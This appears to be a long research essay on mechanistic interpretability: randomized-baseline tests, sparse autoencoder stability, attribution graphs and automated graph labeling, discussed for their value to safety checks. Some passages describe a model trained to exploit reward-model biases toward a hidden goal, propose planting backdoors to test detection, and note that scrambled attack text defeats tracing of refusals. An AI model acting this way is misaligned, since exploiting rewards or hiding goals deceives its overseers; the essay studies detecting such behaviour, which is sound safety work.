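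A plausible-looking entry in the list is also weaker evidence than it seems. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Many interpretability methods produce explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper cites a study in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialized transformers. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find an entry for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing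 about it. A high share of readable entries is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary describes what a model learned.

The paper's remedy is to run the same method on randomized copies of the network. Let T be the score of the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, and let B be the number of randomized copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies do as well as the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is about 0.01.

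The researchers tried this test on probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. Probes for the locations of places did clearly better on the final layers of Pythia 160M than on copies in which the layers were random but the initial word representations were not.

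People who build dictionaries could do the same by training an autoencoder on a randomized copy of the model and comparing how well the two sets of entries can be described. This would take little compute compared with training a large dictionary, and I see little excuse for leaving it out. Passing the test would show that the dictionary reflects something the model learned, but a different dictionary might also pass.

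### Whether any adequate list would do

A defender of enumeration can accept nearly all of this and reply that the list doesn't have to be unique. Two lists could divide a model into different features and still expose the same dangerous mechanism. If every adequate list exposed it, it wouldn't matter which one researchers used.

This reply is good, but it depends on what makes a list adequate. Predicting the output correctly is too weak a standard, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of the same problem. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if either part is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that mentions only B.

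Interventions settle this case. If researchers set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Doing the same with B refutes the explanation that includes only A, so only the explanation with both parts remains. More interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try, since a backup mechanism might operate only in certain contexts.

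Dictionaries that reconstruct a model's activations well can still contain different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on between 5 million and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference even with little data. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the entries strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Some entries had little in common with the reference entries they were paired with. In one pair, the first entry responded to medical words, especially about cancer, and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

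The matches were still increasing at 50 million tokens, so dictionaries trained on enough data might agree much better. The defender could also say that two lists can expose the same mechanism without matching entry by entry. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random initialization. Many entries reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

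The unstable entries were less active, but removing four times as many of them to compensate still did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones. The unstable entries also covered much the same region of activation space in each run, as if each run had drawn different axes through it, so the information was usually present even when the entries differed.

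This is only partly reassuring for a safety check. A mechanism active once in a million tokens would also have almost no effect on average, so its entry could easily be among the unstable ones. And knowing that a mechanism is somewhere in a shared region doesn't help much if each run spreads it over several entries with labels that sound harmless.

Combining the dictionaries from several runs would help find some features. If a feature had a 42% chance of appearing in each run, at least one of nine independent runs would include it 99% of the time. But if it had a 5% chance, nine runs would include it only 37% of the time, and researchers would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

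The defender's reply requires a test of adequacy that researchers can apply without already knowing the danger. It also requires evidence that lists which pass the test reveal dangerous mechanisms in a form people recognize. Researchers could get this evidence by planting a backdoor in a model and training many dictionaries with different sizes, data and random starts. They would give each dictionary that passed the test to a separate team that didn't know what to look for. If there were 20 teams and all of them found the backdoor, the failure rate for backdoors of that kind would be below about 14%, at 95% confidence.

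The 2026 studies measured how much dictionaries agree in general, which is a poor test of whether they would find a backdoor. All the dictionaries could agree and still miss one of the kind Segerie described, because their training text never triggers it.

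## Attribution graphs and the quarter of prompts they explained

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model uses its features to produce a particular token, which a list of features doesn't show. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features influenced one another and the output. A graph needs good features only for the prompt being studied, so it can succeed even if nobody can list every feature in the model. That makes it a tool for behavioral coverage, and the figure of about a quarter of prompts explained comes from this work.

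*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and evaluates it mostly on a small 18-layer research model. Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

### A stand-in for the MLP layers

A transcoder describes what an MLP layer does to its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder only represents the activations at one point in a model. Researchers train the transcoder to predict the layer's output from its input, using only a few active features, so it can take the layer's place.

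Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Let xₗ be the residual stream at layer l and yₗ the MLP output there. The activities of the features and the predicted output are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ D(k→l)aₖ, summed over all layers k ≤ l

The matrix Eₗ detects features at layer l, and D(k→l) contains what the features of layer k add to the output of layer l. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimizes the squared error ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² over all layers at once, plus a penalty on feature activity.

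Letting a feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often repeat and amplify the same information from layer to layer. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misdescribes how the model works if the model builds up the information step by step.

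The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, about 235 of which were active on an average token. Its normalized error was 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5%.

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP layer gives a replacement model. The best one predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues counted only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so easy completions didn't inflate the figure.

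### Matching the original on one prompt

A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study.

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record the transcoder's error, yₗ − ŷₗ, at every layer and token position.
2. They add each error back as a constant. In the graph, these constants appear as error nodes.
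3. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head takes from each position, at their values in the original run. They also fix the numbers by which the model's normalization steps divide the activations.

On this prompt, the local replacement model now produces exactly the same activations and output as the original. This agreement is not evidence that the two work the same way, because even with a useless transcoder the match would be exact, with the error nodes supplying everything.

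The point of fixing so much is that features now affect each other linearly. Apart from its threshold, each feature simply adds up its inputs, so the researchers can divide its activity exactly among its sources. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of s adds to the input of t. To find w(s→t), they follow what s writes into the residual stream through the later layers and the fixed attention heads, and measure how strongly it matches the pattern that t detects. They include only direct routes, which pass through no other feature. If a feature for Texas has an activity of 4 and w is 1.5, its edge has a weight of 6.

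Edges can start at prompt tokens, active features or error nodes, and end at features or possible output tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying Texas as the state, or it could have memorized a connection between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph to find out which it does.

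The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths, then keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. They prune the edges the same way, keeping 98% of the influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, but a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

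Next they label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group features with similar roles into "supernodes". One of the Texas features, for example, is active on text about the state's law and government. The legal part doesn't matter for this prompt, so they group the feature with the others about Texas. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked for every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) is a later attempt.

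In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes saying the name of a capital. The Texas features and this group together activate features that promote saying "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers still had to check that Haiku itself works this way. They inhibited each group of features in Haiku and measured what happened to the others. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Haiku name other state capitals, but had little effect on the features for saying a capital. Inhibiting those features made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features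 with that of California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The swap is strong evidence for an intermediate step, since a memorized link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't lead to Sacramento. The numerical effects of such interventions are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers held the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer, which forced many of the direct effects before that layer to agree with the graph. Only the later effects, including the one on the answer, could really contradict it. They also tried several layers and typically used the one with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often changed little, so they had to push it to a negative multiple of its normal activity.

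Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features influence which others. They also made the same change to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the models diverged much further over the following layers. The method therefore seems more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

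### Two scores for a graph

The share of influence that comes from error nodes gives some idea of how much a graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues measure it with two scores, which Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define explicitly in *Cross-Layer TopK*.

Both begin by turning edge weights into shares. An edge's share is its absolute weight divided by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into the same node, so an edge that inhibits a node counts as much as one of equal size that excites it. The influence I(v) of a node v on the output is the total strength of all paths from v to the output, where a path's strength is the product of its shares. The output has an influence of 1.

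The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that starts at the prompt's tokens:

R = Σ I(v), summed over the prompt's tokens

All other influence starts at error nodes, so 1 − R is their share.

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. Let e(v) be the share of a node's input that comes directly from error nodes. Then

K = Σ I(v)(1 − e(v)) / Σ I(v),

where both sums run over the features and the output.

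A small invented graph for the Dallas prompt might have two features and these edges:

| Target | Source | Edge weight | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | Texas feature | 6 | 60% |
| Output "Austin" | Capital feature | 2 | 20% |
| Output "Austin" | Error node | −2 | 20% |
| Texas feature | Token "Dallas" | 3 | 75% |
| Texas feature | Error node | 1 | 25% |
| Capital feature | Token "capital" | 1.8 | 90% |
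| Capital feature | Error node | 0.2 | 10% |

The Texas feature has an influence of 0.6 and the capital feature 0.2. The scores are

R = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.63

K = (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.79

The replacement score is lower than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. Suppose every node in a chain gets 20% of its input from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.8 for a chain of any length, but the replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 for a chain of two steps and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 for a chain of four.

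This probably explains much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for both types on the 18-layer model, alongside representative graphs for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone". Completeness is almost the same, but the replacement score is much higher for the cross-layer type. On another prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Zhuo and colleagues reported averages over 100 prompts in November 2026, for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model:

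| Type of transcoder | Model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer, Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Cross-layer, Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.62 | 0.90 |

It would be a mistake to read 0.61 as "61% explained". The scores measure how much influence goes through features, whether or not anyone understands those features. A model's own neurons reproduce its MLP outputs exactly, so a graph that included every neuron would have no error nodes and would score 1 on both measures, although nobody could read it. (Researchers do build more selective graphs from neurons, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.)

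Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. One of their transcoders, which left 32% of the variance unexplained, had a slightly higher replacement score than another that left 28% unexplained. They attribute this to the first transcoder having more active features (452 per token, against 360), which gave the influence more paths around the error nodes.

Pruning a graph to make it readable also lowers its completeness score if the removed nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and heavier pruning left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

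### What a quarter of prompts means

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs provide "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say the figure is hard to quantify precisely. It applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers who built the method also chose the prompts and judged the results.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" doesn't define "satisfying" or give the number of prompts. It describes its published examples as cases where the researchers managed to learn something interesting, so "satisfying" probably means roughly that, which is a looser standard than a mechanistic account. The researchers tested the published examples with interventions, but it is unclear whether they tested the rest of the quarter.

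In the formula for coverage, the weights reflect the research team's interests, the score is the team's impression, and the threshold is the level the team found satisfactory. Nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the result, and it is unclear which way the choice of prompts biases it. The team studied some difficult behaviors, such as jailbreaks and rhyming poems, which may have lowered the success rate. But many of the prompts they used to develop the method were short and simple, like completing "The opposite of 'small' is", and people tend to learn which prompts suit their tools. Both of these may have raised the rate.

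A graph also explains only one output token, so a successful graph doesn't explain the rest of the answer. A full account of a 300-token answer from Haiku would need roughly 300 graphs, though many of them would be uninteresting.

Even for that token, Lindsey and colleagues say their discoveries cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some of the computation is in the error nodes, and pruning removes more. The researchers also leave out features they consider boring, such as the many features that only indicate that an arithmetic prompt is about numbers. The model needs those features, but they don't help explain how it picks the right number.

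In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked Qwen models to complete sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it names the profession. The attribution graphs contained features for the planned word, "accountant", which led the model to choose "an". Suppressing these features made correct uses of "an" less likely, and making them five times as active helped models that had chosen the wrong article. Yet only a modest share of the influence on the output went through these features. Much of the rest probably came from features that promote articles in general, without favoring "a" or "an".

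I think this is a good explanation of how the model chooses "an", and researchers could easily call it satisfying, but it is far from a complete account of how the model produces that token. This is why attribution graphs can give satisfying explanations for a quarter of prompts while capturing only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

The figure helps someone decide whether to try the method. For a short prompt with a puzzling answer, a one-in-four chance of learning something is well worth a few hours of work. The figure also shows that the method's successes on a commercial model were not just a few lucky cases. But it doesn't estimate the share of Haiku's ordinary behavior that researchers can explain, and it can't be applied to newer models.

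The one-quarter figure is even less suitable for a safety claim. A single good graph can reveal a harmful mechanism. For example, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. When they inhibited features related to those biases, the probability that the model would start adding an unrequested verse to a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. But they knew about the hidden goal in advance. To show that a mechanism is absent, they would also need to know about the prompts on which the method fails, and those failures are not random.

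### Why the other graphs fail

One of the main reasons attribution graphs fail to explain a prompt is that they leave out how the model computes its attention patterns. The researchers fix these patterns, so a graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show how the model found that name, which is the interesting question, and the older account of induction heads answers it better. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

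The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku picks option B in a question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt and omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. In another case, a user asks Haiku for help with a calculation and suggests an answer. The model works backwards from the suggestion to invent an intermediate step. The graph shows this backwards reasoning but not why the model attended to the suggestion.

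Reconstruction errors can hide the computation an attribution graph is meant to show. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and broken-up words, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably did badly because its training data included little text like this. This is worrying for safety, since people who attack models often use strange text on purpose.

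An attribution graph includes only active features, but sometimes the inactive ones are important. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which seem to be active by default when it acts as an assistant. Features for familiar names suppress them. When a user asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such cases are hard to find without already having a guess, because only a few hundred of the 30 million features are active per token. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones switch on.

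Other graphs are too complicated to understand, partly because of feature splitting, which affects transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. There was none, and larger transcoders had even narrower features.

Labels are another source of error. Addition is a rare case where researchers can check labels, because they can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given features based on examples of text. One feature they had labeled as detecting sums that end in 5 actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect labels in vaguer areas, such as refusals, to be worse.

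Addition also shows how a graph can be right about one prompt and miss the general method. *The circuits research landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, compares a graph to a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, somewhat as the modular addition network does. The graphs show a collection of lookup tables instead, because training a transcoder preserves information but not necessarily geometry.

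Long prompts make all of this harder. The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper for an open-source library that builds these graphs. The number of possible edges grows with the square of prompt length, so a prompt 100 times as long has about 10,000 times as many. Hanna and Ameisen limited their graphs to the 7,500 most influential features to save memory. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues lists prompts of thousands of tokens as an open question, including whether influence would be concentrated at a few positions or spread across many.

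### Tracing attention

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a way to explain why a head attends where it does. An attention head compares the position that is looking for information (the query) with each position it could take information from (the keys). For activations x at the query and z at a key, the basic score is

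score = xᵀWz,

where W is a fixed matrix for that head. The head then converts its scores for all positions into shares of attention.

A sparse autoencoder can rewrite x as a sum of features with strengths fᵢ and directions dᵢ, and z as a sum with strengths gⱼ and directions uⱼ. Multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢⱼ fᵢgⱼ(dᵢᵀWuⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, one at each position. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the bracketed term is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues call these contributions QK attributions, after the usual letters for queries and keys, and list them from largest to smallest.

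The researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. In the original graphs, an edge can cross several layers, and at each layer the information can pass through any head or skip them all. An edge that crosses five layers with 12 heads each has 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and they can calculate each head's share of it. But the effects of features through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so the edges may hold only for very similar inputs.

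This fills in the missing part of the Aunt Sally example. Some heads copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt" onto the first "Sally", which gives that position features for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for a name, specifically that of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the key at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested generic names for aunts.

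They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. Other heads had apparently been compensating, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

In the multiple-choice example, the heads favored positions with features for a correct answer, especially when the context called for choosing an option. Kamath and colleagues also examined the French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small). They found heads that respond to features for opposites, and inhibiting those features led Haiku to suggest French words similar in meaning to "petit".

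QK attributions fill the most serious gap in the original method, but they don't fully explain attention. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a complete explanation must also cover why the head didn't attend elsewhere. The contributions for the other positions are available, but someone has to look through them by hand. The analysis of Aunt Sally also ignores word order, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts. Finally, a single score can involve many pairs of features, with 10,000 pairs for every head if each position has 100 active features.

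Other researchers have tried replacing attention layers with simpler parts, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) recovers the induction circuit of a two-layer model this way. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers graphs that use both kinds of replacement.

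Researchers can also change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. The graphs then needed 16 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. However, these graphs explain the retrained model, which may not work in the same way as the original.

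### Whether there is a newer figure

There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate of the share of prompts that attribution graphs explain, for Claude or any other model. It's reasonable to expect that QK attributions raised the share, since they explain cases that the graphs previously couldn't. But Kamath and colleagues present them through case studies, which can't measure the size of the increase.

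More recent papers tend to report graph scores. Zhuo and colleagues at least sampled their 100 prompts at random, but they kept only prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly and that token had not appeared earlier in the prompt. This excludes cases like Aunt Sally, where the model copies a word and attention matters most. Nobody judged whether the graphs were satisfying.

Researchers have the tools to produce a better figure. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a release that lets anyone build graphs for several open models, and by August 2025 people had generated over 7,000 of them on Neuronpedia. A team could have outsiders judge the graphs for 400 random prompts by a standard fixed in advance. Most of the work would be reading the graphs. At two hours each, they would take one person about 20 working weeks, so the study would be much more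 practical if software could do a first reading.

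## Automatic reading of attribution graphs

The slowest part of reading an attribution graph is sorting its features into supernodes and naming them. In 2026, researchers published or substantially revised three systems that do this automatically and efficiently enough to run on thousands of prompts. None has yet produced a coverage figure, partly because sensibly named groups may not explain how the model reached its answer.

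### Graphs built from neurons

Software that labels a graph can't recover the computation in its error nodes. Graphs built from a model's own neurons have no error nodes. In Llama models, for example, the output of an MLP layer is exactly

y = Σᵤ hᵤvᵤ,

where hᵤ is the output of neuron u and vᵤ is the fixed direction in which it writes to the residual stream.

Many researchers expected neuron graphs to be too large to read, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* presents evidence against this. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which it should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by

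Δhᵤ × ∂T/∂hᵤ,

where T is the gap between the scores of the two verbs and Δhᵤ is the difference the subject's number makes to the neuron's output. They then kept the top-ranked neurons and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the gap, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had to be about as large.

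Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, which used the outputs of MLP layers. Those outputs mix the neurons' contributions, and circuits built from the outputs were about 100 times larger.

Neuron graphs are still incomplete because they drop every neuron below a cutoff and, like the original attribution graphs, hold attention patterns fixed. They also take a lot of work to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method kept 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals, so the group captures a real step in the model's computation. But the explanation doesn't cover the other 234 neurons.

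### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this sorting in *ADAG*. The usual labels are based on the words where a neuron is most active, so they can miss a cause much earlier in the text. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activity well only in Llama's first three layers.

ADAG therefore computes two profiles of each neuron on each prompt. The input profile records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity, and the output profile records how much the neuron contributed to each of the model's five most likely outputs. To compare two neurons, ADAG measures the similarity of their input profiles (a) and of their output profiles (b), and sets negative values to zero. It then averages 2ab/(a + b) over the prompts on which both neurons appear.

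If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, this formula gives 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. The formula therefore separates neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions. With 64 groups, 0.0% of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for a standard clustering method.

One language model then writes several descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's profiles from each description. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real profiles. Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with a human expert's for eight groups from the Dallas question. For input profiles, the average correlation was 0.77 for ADAG and 0.78 for the expert. For output profiles, it was 0.81 for ADAG and 0.65 for the expert.

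This comparison favors the software, because ADAG chose the best of 20 attempts using the same score that was used for the comparison. ADAG also seems to have scored descriptions on the prompts that produced them, so a high correlation doesn't show that a description would hold for new prompts.

Arora and colleagues then ran the whole system on 50 questions about state capitals. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labeled "capital city first token" made it answer "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group cut Austin to 52.7% and raised Oklahoma to 22.1%. On a question whose answer is Atlanta, the model tended to answer "Georgia". The researchers switched off 20 groups in turn, and Atlanta became the top answer only when they switched off the one labeled "state name bias". This test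 gave a useful diagnosis of the error without anyone having to read the graph.

However, the labels can vary a lot. The paper contains two sets of short labels for the groups, and one group is labeled "not[factual city answers]" in one set and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other. Someone who saw only the second label would have a much narrower idea of what the group suppresses.

Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to find groups of neurons that affect how often Llama gives harmful medical advice. Computing the graphs for 10,000 addition problems took only about six hours on four GPUs.

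### Asking a language model to sort the features

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler method on transcoder graphs for Gemma 2 2B. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes. GPT-5 mini then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the others in batches, and cleaned up the result. The model could leave irrelevant features ungrouped. Annotating a heavily pruned graph cost about 5 cents, and annotating one with around 585 features cost about 60 cents, so 400 graphs would cost between $20 and $240.

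They compared the automatic groups with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and tried to pick out the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. When it had to pick out texts that activate a group's features, it scored about 82% for both kinds of group. The first test probably favors the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of descriptions that the judging model read.

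Patel and colleagues also asked 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing some place. The software found a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. Amplifying these groups made the correct answer more likely and suppressing them made it less likely, even on questions the model had got wrong. The rate is impressive, but the researchers knew in advance which intermediate step to look for.

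The results for addition were much worse. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact sum of single digits. The software produced 1,885 groups for about 200 addition problems, and a language model judged that only 12 of them named any arithmetic mechanism. Most had names like "plus sign" or "digit tokens". Yet on 20 of these graphs, the judge picked out the right feature 87% of the time, a higher rate than for the human groups on other prompts. A coverage study that used this score as its standard would count addition as explained even though the software had missed the mechanism.

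Neuron graphs were also harder to label. On the capitals questions, the software placed 22% of neurons in groups, compared with 60% of transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. Part of the difference may come from graph size, since the neuron graphs averaged about 148 nodes and the transcoder graphs about 45. Still, avoiding error nodes may mean accepting more nodes that can't be labeled.

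### Labeling features with extra prompts

A feature's activity on one prompt can be misleading. In the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B, one feature apparently promotes the word "capital". On that prompt it looks like a detector for "is", because it is active there. On other prompts it is active on "is", "the" and "as", but mainly when "capital" comes next.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, built a system around this idea. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. The software records where each feature is most active and applies fixed rules. For example, if a feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the prompts and on no other word, the software treats it as a detector for that word. It then groups features that have the same role and name.

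For the Dallas graph, the system put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. With all other features treated as errors, this smaller graph scored 0.53 on replacement and 0.83 on completeness. An earlier version of the work reported the same two figures as averages for two questions about capitals. A human-made version of the Dallas graph scored 0.30 and 0.70, but it used only 21 features, and including more features tends to raise both scores. The scores also depend only on which features are in the graph, so shuffling all the names would not change them.

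Birardi and Paulo therefore tested the names separately, in a revision from June 2026. To change an answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul, for example, they suppressed groups named after Indiana and its capital and amplified groups named after Minnesota and its capital. They compared this with changing random features, using the same number in each layer:

| Question | Pairs tested | Success with named groups | Success with random features |
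|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Choosing features by their influence in the graph, without using their names, worked for only 4.2% of the state pairs. So the names carry information about what the features do, and neither graph score could show this. Birardi and Paulo also made Austin the target for the other 49 states, because people had already grouped the features for Dallas. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38.

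However, a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. The comparison with random features is fair, because those got the same search. But the researchers could predict from the names only which answer the model would move to, and they had to find by trial which intervention would move it.

### What should count as success

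The easiest test is to compare a system's labels with human labels, but people also mislabel features and can't label mechanisms they haven't found. A system that scores well on the Dallas question may merely produce the groups its designers expected.

Interventions are a better test because their results can contradict a label. They still need controls like those of Birardi and Paulo, since a large enough change to almost any part of a model will alter its output. An intervention on the original prompt also doesn't show whether the explanation applies to other prompts.

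Predicting behavior on new inputs would test that directly. For example, if the label "state name bias" is right, Llama should tend to answer with the state's name on other questions where that group is highly active. Researchers could list those questions before looking at the answers. The tests of ADAG and the other two systems didn't measure whether the machine-written explanation helps someone predict the model's answers.

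A competition described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to such a test. Entrants are given olympiad mathematics problems that a model has solved and predict whether it would also solve altered versions, such as a geometry problem with different side lengths. The planned test set has 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases. In early trials on one model, a probe of its activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

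But the challenge tests predictions, not explanations of graphs. The rules let entrants use token probabilities or any other statistics about the model's behavior, so an entry could win without explaining how the model solves any of the problems.

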